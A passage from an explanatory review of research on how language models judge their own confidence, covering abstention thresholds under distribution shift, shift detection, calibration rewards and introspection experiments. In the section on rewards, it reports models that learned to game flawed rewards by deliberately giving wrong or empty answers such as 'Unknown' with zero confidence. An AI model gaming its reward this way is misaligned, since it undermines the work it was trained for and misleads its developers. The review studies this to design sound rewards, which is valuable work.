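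In the opposite direction, with a threshold set on hard questions, the models answered none of the easy ones. With a threshold set on easy questions, they would have answered all the easy ones, with fewer than 1% errors. Probably no threshold could meet the 10% limit on the hard questions, in which case the method answers nothing. Salem and colleagues instead say the threshold was so strict that even easy questions failed it, but given how they sorted the questions, any threshold that accepted a single hard question would also have accepted every easy one.

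Abstaining from every question made sense when the questions were hard, because the models would have made too many errors, but it was wasteful when they were easy. A supervisor who saw only that a system had stopped answering would have to grade some new cases to tell whether it was right to stop.

A milder change in the mix of questions also pushed error rates above the limit in many trials. Salem and colleagues set a single threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix that was 50% hard and 17% easy. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of 500 random trials, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 32%. Without the change, the rates were 11% and 9%, already above the 5% the method was meant to allow. Many of the violations must have been small, since Qwen's average error rate after the change was 9.9%.

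The single threshold fails because it limits the average error rate over the original mix of questions, where few errors on easy questions offset many on hard ones. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty eliminated the violations for Qwen and Llama, but applying them requires knowing the difficulty level of each new question.

Stricter rules also mean fewer answers. The full method, which sets thresholds for groups and subgroups, cut the share of questions Qwen answered from 85% to 48% in tests without a shift. Tightening a single threshold until it released equally few answers controlled errors within each group about as well. Most of the safety benefit therefore came from answering less, although the full method sets a suitable level of caution automatically.

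### New questions and new prompts

An abstention policy that is useful on one set of questions can do worse than answering nothing when applied to another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B answered factual questions, and a separately trained version of the model, the selector, estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers trained and calibrated the selector on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions.

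With a confidence threshold of t, a right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t, and an abstention scored zero. The researchers used thresholds of 65% and 85%:

| Result | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 30.9% | 9.5% |
| Errors among answers, both thresholds combined | 14.5% | 43.0% |
| Errors among answers, 65% threshold | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| Errors among answers, 85% threshold | 11.3% | 33.8% |
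| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Average points per question | 0.042 | −0.012 |

The selector released far fewer answers on NQ-Open, but still too many. If its probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 15% of the answers above the 85% threshold would have been wrong. It would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Some answers recorded as errors were correct but worded differently from the reference. Terven and colleagues reviewed a sample and found 19 such cases in NQ-Open. Correcting them raised the average score to −0.004, which still gave no evidence that the policy was better than abstaining.

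The AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, so the selector still ranked answers fairly well. Much of the problem was that its probabilities were too high. New labels could probably correct this, though the researchers did not try it. The same correction would help much less with the degraded satellite images, where the ranking had also deteriorated.

Self-assessment can also fail when the system changes but the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt and then changed the prompt. More formal wording made little difference, but a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning raised the error rate among released answers from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold, set on examples with the new prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

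They also compressed the models to use less memory, and the average error rate stayed below 10%. But they set a new threshold for each compressed version, so the test does not show whether an old threshold would still have worked after the update.

### Detecting a shift separately

A model's confidence can stay high after a shift, so a separate program might monitor for the shift itself. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. Each test began with 200 familiar cases, followed by 200 that could include shifted ones.

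Some shifts were easy to detect. When all the later messages came from a new domain, or when about half of them fitted none of the listed topics, the best detectors raised an alarm in at least 97% of tests, usually within about 13 messages. These detectors tracked either how far the inputs were from earlier ones or how risky the decisions looked.

The same detectors almost never detected a change in how common each topic was, because every message still looked familiar and the model was just as confident. A test that compared the frequency of each predicted topic with its usual frequency detected the change 95% of the time for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 messages. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of tests without a shift, above the 5% target.

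An alarm does not show whether the answers have become worse. The change in topic frequencies did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. But when the researchers removed the correct option from the list, making every answer wrong, the system still answered about 60% of the time.

Detecting a harmful shift does not make the remaining answers safe. After an alarm, one system switched to a stricter confidence threshold for answering. On exam questions from many academic subjects, the system still exceeded a 10% error limit in 44% of tests with the smaller of two models, compared with 98% for a simpler system that never switched. With the larger model, the rate fell only from 100% to 84%. Many of the larger model's errors had high confidence, so the stricter threshold did not remove them.

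### Recalibrating on new labels

Labels from the original conditions are of limited use for correcting a model's confidence in new ones. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clean images and applied it to cloudy ones. For the Earth-trained encoders, the average expected calibration error under moderate cloud was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. Replacing the simple classifier with one that models its own uncertainty roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

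New labels help if there are enough of them. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from a harder collection of academic questions to the science questions. The old threshold let it answer 29% of them. They then set new thresholds using different numbers of labelled science questions:

| New labelled questions | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
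| 500 | 70% |

With only 25 labels, the method could not release any answers, even if the model got every labelled question right, because certifying an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 labels, and more if the model gets any of them wrong.

The labels must also be accurate. When Salem and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels used to set Qwen's threshold, the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 57%. With 10% changed, the share was 8.5%. Random mistakes make correct answers look wrong, so the method becomes too cautious. A grader who repeatedly accepted the same wrong answer could make the method not cautious enough, but this experiment did not test that.

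### Certified abstention with adaptation

Saeed and colleagues combined their detectors with a certified threshold and a method for retraining the model. They first trained a small program to predict errors from signals such as the model's uncertainty. The training used familiar tasks and two additional tasks that served as practice for changed conditions. They then chose a threshold that kept the error rate below 10% on separate calibration data, with 90% confidence.

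This system was tested in nine shifted situations with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests per model. It exceeded the 10% limit in 4 tests with the smaller model and 6 with the larger. A threshold on the model's highest probability, certified in a similar way, failed in 15 tests with the smaller model and 5 with the larger, so the new system helped the smaller model a lot but not the larger one. The new system answered 33% of shifted cases with the smaller model and 60% with the larger.

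Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a shift the system has not seen, so these results only describe past performance. With a stricter 5% limit, the system could not certify a threshold in most runs and answered almost no shifted cases, so its lack of violations at that limit is not evidence of good judgement.

For some shifts, no confidence threshold was useful. On banking requests and financial tweets, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. Abstaining kept those errors from reaching users, but the model had to improve before it could handle these tasks.

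The researchers retrained the model on 300 labelled examples of each new task. They kept an update only if it clearly improved results on 80 other examples and did not lower accuracy on earlier tasks by more than 5 percentage points. Retraining raised the smaller model's accuracy on banking requests from about 19% to 55%, and the rule correctly rejected every update when the data had not shifted. With the larger model, the rule also rejected apparent gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points on financial tweets, because 80 examples were too few to confirm them.

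Retraining changes the system, so it needs a new threshold. In one run with each model, the researchers tried to certify new thresholds using 160 labelled examples per task. On customer requests that often matched none of the listed topics, both models answered a substantial share with fewer than 5% errors. On financial tweets, the smaller model answered only 1.2% of cases and got 40% of those wrong, while the larger answered 7.3% and got 27% wrong. The smaller model also exceeded the error limit on its original tasks, with 11.6% errors. On banking requests, the researchers could not certify a threshold for either model, although accuracy had improved.

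### What stress tests can cover

All these experiments are stress tests, in which researchers choose a change and measure its effect. A failure shows that the system's confidence is unreliable under that change, but a success may not hold under other changes. In the satellite study, an encoder called Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated under moderate cloud but only average under motion blur. The encoders' ECE ranking on clean images also had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud.

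Artificial tests may also differ from the changes they are meant to represent. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the strength of cloud and sensor noise for each collection of images, so the same severity level did not correspond to the same physical conditions in every collection. They did not test rotated or rescaled images, and they warn that tests with artificial corruption can't replace tests on real changes.

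More tests help, but a team can test only for changes it thinks of. The owner of the invoice program might test it on blurred scans, foreign languages and handwriting without considering that a supplier could print the amount before tax beside "Total". The program could pass every test and still make the same expensive mistake on each of that supplier's invoices. A shift detector might flag the new layout, but only if it monitors a feature that has changed.

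Checking a random sample of released answers can reveal errors whose cause nobody predicted. Suppose a clerk checks 20 released invoices a day. At the original error rate of 2%, the clerk would find about two errors in a five-day week. At 24%, the clerk would find about five a day, and the problem would soon be obvious. Rare problems would take longer to find. If the misleading invoices were only 1 in 200 of those released, the clerk would see one about every ten working days, even if the program got all of them wrong.

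## Training experiments that reward accurate self-assessment

The corrections in the previous section mostly change how a supervisor uses a model's confidence. Developers can also train the model to report its confidence more accurately by tying part of its reward to the accuracy of those reports. Since 2025, several groups have done this, mostly with small models and short questions.

### Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

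*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and it will produce some false statements wherever it cannot tell them from facts. For example, a model that has seen thousands of birthdays can write a plausible date for a person it knows nothing about. Later training should remove these errors, but developers tune their models to do well on tests that mostly reward guessing, as the first section explained.

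*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restated the argument in *Nature*. Greater knowledge alone will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. But a model can avoid these errors by abstaining when it is uncertain. The 2025 paper proposes changing how the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards are scored, rather than adding more tests for hallucination.

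Training for reasoning usually has the same bias toward guessing. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores the correct ones 1 and the rest 0, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Since "I don't know" scores 0, just as a wrong answer does, the model loses nothing by guessing, and a lucky guess scores as much as an answer it knew. The model's stated confidence does not affect the reward, so training does not correct it.

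In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way and then asked for its confidence in each answer. The confidence scores were nearly always between 90% and 100%, and their AUROC was 0.50, so they were no better than chance for finding errors.

### A reward for honest confidence

The Brier score, as the first section noted, is a proper scoring rule, so an honest report gets the best expected score. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q, the average penalty is

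p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the report is accurate. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, a model with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so training would make it overconfident.

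The Brier score is not enough by itself, because p(1 − p) is also zero when an answer is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for its Brier score, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

Their solution was to add a point for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − (q − outcome)²

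If a model honestly reports p, the chance that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, one with a 30% chance has 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer has 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance, provided that the report has no other consequences for the model.

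This reward is closely related to the test scoring in the first section, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error so that answering is worthwhile only above confidence t. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved that averaging such tests over many thresholds produces a reward that favours both accuracy and honesty. Suppose an examiner picks t at random, with probability proportional to 1 − t so that low thresholds are more common, and the model answers only when its confidence q is above t. Its average score is then 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, which is exactly the reward above. Training with this reward in effect prepares a model for every threshold at once, so a supervisor can choose the threshold later.

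### Rewards that favour wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also proper. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Combined with a point for correctness, it has an expected value of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for an honest report. At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, so a model that is honestly 50% sure would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report a confidence of 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty causes a milder version of the same problem:

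| Chance of being right, honestly reported | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and double Brier | Correctness and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, a model earns more by failing deliberately whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. With the double Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%. A proper score avoids this problem if a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. The logarithmic score breaks this condition because its penalty has no upper limit. At 1% confidence, a right answer loses about 3.6, while a wrong one loses only about 0.01.

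Damani and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task where the model predicted the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the Brier reward kept it making real predictions, 34% of which were right.

They found no such collapse on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic reward and 62.1% with the Brier reward. Tan and colleagues did find it, using a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. They removed two paragraphs at random from the text supplied with each question, which made some questions much harder, and measured accuracy at each level of difficulty:

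| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20% | 6% | 2% |

As the theory predicts, the relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, because the model is least likely to get those right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on the original HotpotQA neither did much harm. The theory can therefore be used to identify risky rewards, but not to predict when a model will learn to exploit the loophole. Damani and colleagues suspect that this depends on the data and the size of the model.

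The logarithmic score can be used if it has a smaller weight and extreme reports are limited. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about a fifth, which makes it safe for any confidence above about 0.5%. Accuracy stayed close to normal.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often lacked the text it needed to answer with certainty. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and its confidence in the answer. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with all the relevant text and on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and science.

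| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

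Training with the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and left accuracy nearly unchanged. It also did slightly better than training a second model of the same size only to judge the first one's answers, an approach that takes far more computing to run.

On the other collections, the error was less than half that of the model rewarded only for correctness, but it was still 0.21. The Brier score was also 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% on every question. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high. They also added up the model's confidence in different answers to the same question, which should total no more than 100% when only one can be right. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on less familiar questions, so the model was confident in answers that contradicted each other.

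Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Another reward scheme gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. It left the expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.31, probably because it teaches a model only whether its chance of success is above or below 50%. For good calibration, the reward probably has to depend on the confidence the model states.

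Training reduced OLMo-2-7B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09, but Qwen3-8B's only fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Both models had an AUROC of just 0.58 after training, so their confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Training on mathematics also had a side effect in one version of the model, which first studied written examples of uncertainty analysis and then trained with the Brier reward. This version had the best calibration in that experiment, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model rewarded only for correctness. The researchers found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

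### Differences between safe rewards

Rewards that all favour honesty in theory can still produce different models, because training is short and noisy and each reward penalises errors differently. Tan and colleagues designed a series of safe rewards that penalise overconfidence with increasing severity. Models trained with the stricter rewards were generally less overconfident. This could be useful for handing over tasks, where overconfidence often does more damage than underconfidence. But in the experiment on difficult mathematics problems, accuracy on easy questions was 33% with the strictest reward, compared with 51% with the ordinary Brier reward. The strictest reward gives the model no incentive to fail, so the drop in accuracy may come from the training process itself.

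Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper scoring rules on a different task. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict whether events in the news would happen, such as a candidate winning an election. The model trained on 7,076 questions with known outcomes, using only articles from before a cutoff date. The logarithmic score is safe for this task even without a reward for correctness, because the model cannot choose an easier event or make its forecast come true.

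On 965 new questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.186 and an ECE of 0.110. Training with either the Brier or the logarithmic score lowered the Brier score to 0.165. Training with the logarithmic score gave the lowest ECE, 0.043, while training with the Brier score gave the highest AUROC, 0.75. Of the scoring rules tested, one that concentrates on forecasts near 50% did worst, with an ECE of 0.095.

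A statistical breakdown suggested that the model trained with the Brier score used more relevant information, while the model trained with the logarithmic score made forecasts with less random variation. That difference persisted when the researchers repeated both runs with three random starting points, but the small differences in overall score were less consistent. They trained with each of the other three rules only once, so the full ranking is uncertain. The choice of rule mattered less than using one at all, since all five improved on the original model.

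Reinforcement learning often divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question. Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it changes how much each error counts from one question to the next, which can undo the incentive to be honest. Damani's and Tan's groups also left it out.

### What the trained confidence measures

A model could learn to predict its own accuracy in more than one way. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated which way models learn by training ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

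For each question, the researchers calculated two quantities from the probabilities the model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Output consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are, on a scale from 0 (all options equal) to 1 (everything on one option). The formula is 1 minus the entropy of the answers divided by its largest possible value. Consistency does not depend on which option is right:

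| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Right option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | B | 0.25 | 0 |

The training adjusted each model slightly and added a probe that read its final layer. It penalized the squared difference between the prediction and the model's true accuracy, so it did not reward a model for predicting consistency. The researchers excluded whole topics from training, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, and tested the models on those.

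Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model and set of questions. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first is based on numbers the models wrote and the second on the probe.

On science and medicine, however, the predictions matched the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, they correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The prediction errors were concentrated on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy was near zero but the predictions were often high. The predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the true accuracy on many questions was lower.

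On arithmetic, the same model's predictions instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out topic was easy multiplication, which is very similar to the easy addition and harder multiplication used in training.

Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on every subject. Models trained on arithmetic still tracked accuracy on arithmetic but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every subject. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions were generally closer to accuracy when a question resembled the training questions and closer to consistency when it did not.

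Most of the clear accuracy tracking on held-out topics came from arithmetic, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was similarity to the training data or something special about arithmetic. But the order in which the models learned supports similarity. On science and medicine, they learned to track consistency early. Later, they learned their accuracy on the individual training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to new topics.

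A model can detect how strongly it favours one answer on any question, which may be why consistency tracking carries over so well. To rule out that the probe was just reading the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its final layer, the researchers repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. This probe still tracked consistency but lost most of its ability to track accuracy, and its average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55.

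Consistency cannot reveal mistakes that a model makes every time, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia in the earlier example. If the model's training text often repeated a mistake, the false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. Yax and colleagues conclude that such errors may be undetectable from the model's internal signals.

Training a model to report its confidence accurately on one subject can leave it poorly calibrated on another. Suppose a model has a firm answer to each of 100 medical questions, and 90 of its answers are right. Training teaches it to report 90% confidence whenever its answer is firm. On a new subject where only 60 of its 100 firm answers are right, it will still report 90% for each, so its reports won't distinguish the 40 wrong answers from the rest.

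### Confidence before and after reasoning

Yax and colleagues' models had to predict their accuracy without working on the question, but a model that reasons first can notice mistakes in its own work. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to report confidence both before reasoning and after answering. They argue that the two reports need different targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve such a problem, so the target is the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, the target is whether that answer is right.

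If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for its initial confidence is 75% in every attempt. The target for its final confidence is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. The reward combines the usual point for a correct answer with a squared-error score for each of the two confidence reports.

At first, the initial confidence collapsed to a few values. All attempts at a problem share one target for it, so its reward varied little between attempts and had little effect on training compared with the other rewards. The researchers therefore began by training only the initial confidence, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of the 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

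On mathematics problems like those in training, the smaller model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for the researchers' own version of Damani and colleagues' method and 0.211 for a model rewarded only for correctness. With the larger model, the first two methods were nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.029. These figures probably make every method look slightly better calibrated than it is, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

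Another method in the comparison asked for confidence only before reasoning. With the larger model, it had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.51, so its reports were about as useful as those of the flat system in the first section.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether matching them mattered. On mathematics, the smaller model did about as well with the swapped targets. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, both models had a lower ECE with the matched targets. This is good evidence that the choice of target affects how well calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions. But confidence changed only modestly after reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 4 when it was wrong.

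### How far calibration carries over to new tasks

Several of these groups say that their methods generalise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, make the claim for a simpler method, which applies the Brier score directly to the probabilities a model gives to each possible confidence number. They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other sets of questions. The table below puts their results after those of Damani's and Finlay's groups:

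| Model | Trained on | ECE on similar questions | Average ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Cohere 7B | Mathematics | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.16 |
| Cohere 30B | Mathematics | 0.16 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
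| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

The first four rows start from a model rewarded only for correctness, the last three start from the original model, and the test sets differ. Calibration on unfamiliar questions still improved in every row, though in every row except the last, the remaining error was larger than on questions like those in training, usually by several times.

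As with the bug-finding reviews described earlier, some of the improvement on unfamiliar questions may come from lower confidence rather than better recognition of mistakes. AUROC can separate the two effects. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on the other sets, so the model did get better at ranking its answers. In Finlay and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model's AUROC on difficult science questions was 0.585, almost the same as the 0.584 before any of this training.

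SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, was the hardest test. Finlay and colleagues' smaller model got only 5% of these right. Its Brier score improved from 0.69 with the correctness-only reward to 0.16 with their reward, but it would have scored 0.05 if it had reported 5% confidence on every question.

These results are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues. Output consistency can be used as a signal on any subject, so a model that learns to report it will usually do better on new subjects than one that reports 95% on everything. But it will still report high confidence on questions it consistently gets wrong, so its reports will be too high wherever such questions are common. Li and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA fit this account. Its questions often mislead people, so a model trained on human writing may well have learned the same mistakes. After training, two of the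 three models had their highest ECE among the four unfamiliar sets on TruthfulQA, and the third had nearly its highest there.

But the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Yax and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, did not allow reasoning and measured the model's confidence before it answered. Damani's and Finlay's groups let models reason and then judge a finished answer, so a model could find a contradiction in its own work. This should help more with mathematics than with recalling a fact, where there may be no work to check. A direct test would compare a trained model's confidence on questions it almost always gets wrong in the same way with its confidence on questions it reliably gets right.

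### Larger models and longer tasks

The largest model trained to judge its own answers in these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and the forecasting model had 120 billion. None of the groups trained a leading commercial model. Such models learn from a much wider range of tasks, so fewer questions would be unfamiliar to them, and Damani and colleagues expect more varied training to help. Size alone may not be enough, since Finlay and colleagues' larger model was no better calibrated on unfamiliar questions than their smaller one. However, the two models also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

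None of these experiments used long tasks either, and extending the methods to them would take much more running time. Damani and colleagues generated 32 responses to each of 20,000 questions, or 640,000 in total. If each response were an hour of work by a coding agent, the training would take 73 years of running time, though many agents could work at once. Using fewer attempts per task would reduce this, but it would also make Finlay and colleagues' target for initial confidence less accurate, since the target depends on how often the model succeeds at the same task.

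Asking a model for its confidence at the start of a long task could also weaken its incentive to do the work. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that has already reported confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it succeeds and −q² if it fails, a difference of 2q. After reporting 10%, it would gain only 0.2 by succeeding, instead of the 1 it would gain under the ordinary reward. This problem does not arise in their experiments, because the model reports its confidence after answering. Finlay and colleagues' method mostly avoids the problem because the target for initial confidence is an average over many attempts, so one attempt barely changes the target.

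Grading is another difficulty. All the rewards for self-assessment treat an answer as either right or wrong, but long tasks often succeed only in part. Tan and colleagues also warn that grading mistakes can carry over into a model's confidence. The tests used to grade software can miss faults, so a model trained on them would learn to predict whether its work will pass, which may be quite different from whether the work is correct.

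## Experiments on whether models can read their own internal states

When a model predicts that it will fail at a task, it may be going by how hard the task looks, which an outsider could judge just as well. It may also be using information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs lacks, such as how weakly it recalls the relevant facts. Researchers call access to such information "privileged access".

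Earlier results suggest that models rely mostly on information an outsider could also see. Suvarna and colleagues found that a large and a small model were equally confident about a task that only the large one ever solved. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's P(IK) was only slightly higher on questions that only it answered correctly than on questions that only another model answered correctly.

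If a self-assessment contains only what can be learned from the model's past results, a supervisor could replace it with a separate program trained on those results. The program would have no incentive to exaggerate, and an auditor could test it without involving the model. The main reason to ask the model would be that it has information the program can't get.

### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

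In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In one example, a model continues the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the second character of its response to that phrase would be, and the correct answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

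They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and compared the two on six collections of prompts that neither had seen in training:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
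| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than another model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself with only 33% accuracy, about what it would get by always guessing the most common answer.

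The models might have memorised facts about themselves during training. To check this, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35% of the time and the old behaviour 22% of the time. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on the model's current state.

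Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, meaning that a model internally computes its answer and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response.

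Self-simulation is also of limited use for judging competence. A model that knows it would answer "Sydney" still has to work out whether Sydney is right, and Binder and colleagues point out that it has no direct access to the truth. Self-prediction had no advantage in a test closer to reliability, predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

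### The cost of finding out another way

An outsider who can run a model can see its next word without having to predict it, so Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Under this definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet the stricter one. For example, a model might infer from its own erratic paragraph that its temperature is high, but another model could infer the same thing by reading the paragraph.

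By this standard, Binder and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks, because running Llama on the prompt takes about as much computing as asking Llama to predict its own behavior, and is more accurate. Self-prediction would be most valuable for tasks that take hours, where a forecast takes far less computing than an attempt. But the failures on film reviews and stories suggest that self-prediction stops working on tasks much shorter than that.

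*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's group trained two OpenAI models to choose between options, such as flats or refrigerators, on behalf of imaginary people. Each person had random preferences about five attributes, and the models learned these preferences only from examples of choices. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute, and the answers correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models that had not been trained on the example choices could not guess the weights. Training the models to report their weights accurately raised the correlations to about 0.75 for kinds of choice not used in that training.

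Plunkett's group acknowledges that the training may have taught the models a fact about their preferences that they later recalled. The preferences were also stable traits, whereas a supervisor usually needs to know whether one particular attempt will succeed.

### Concept injection

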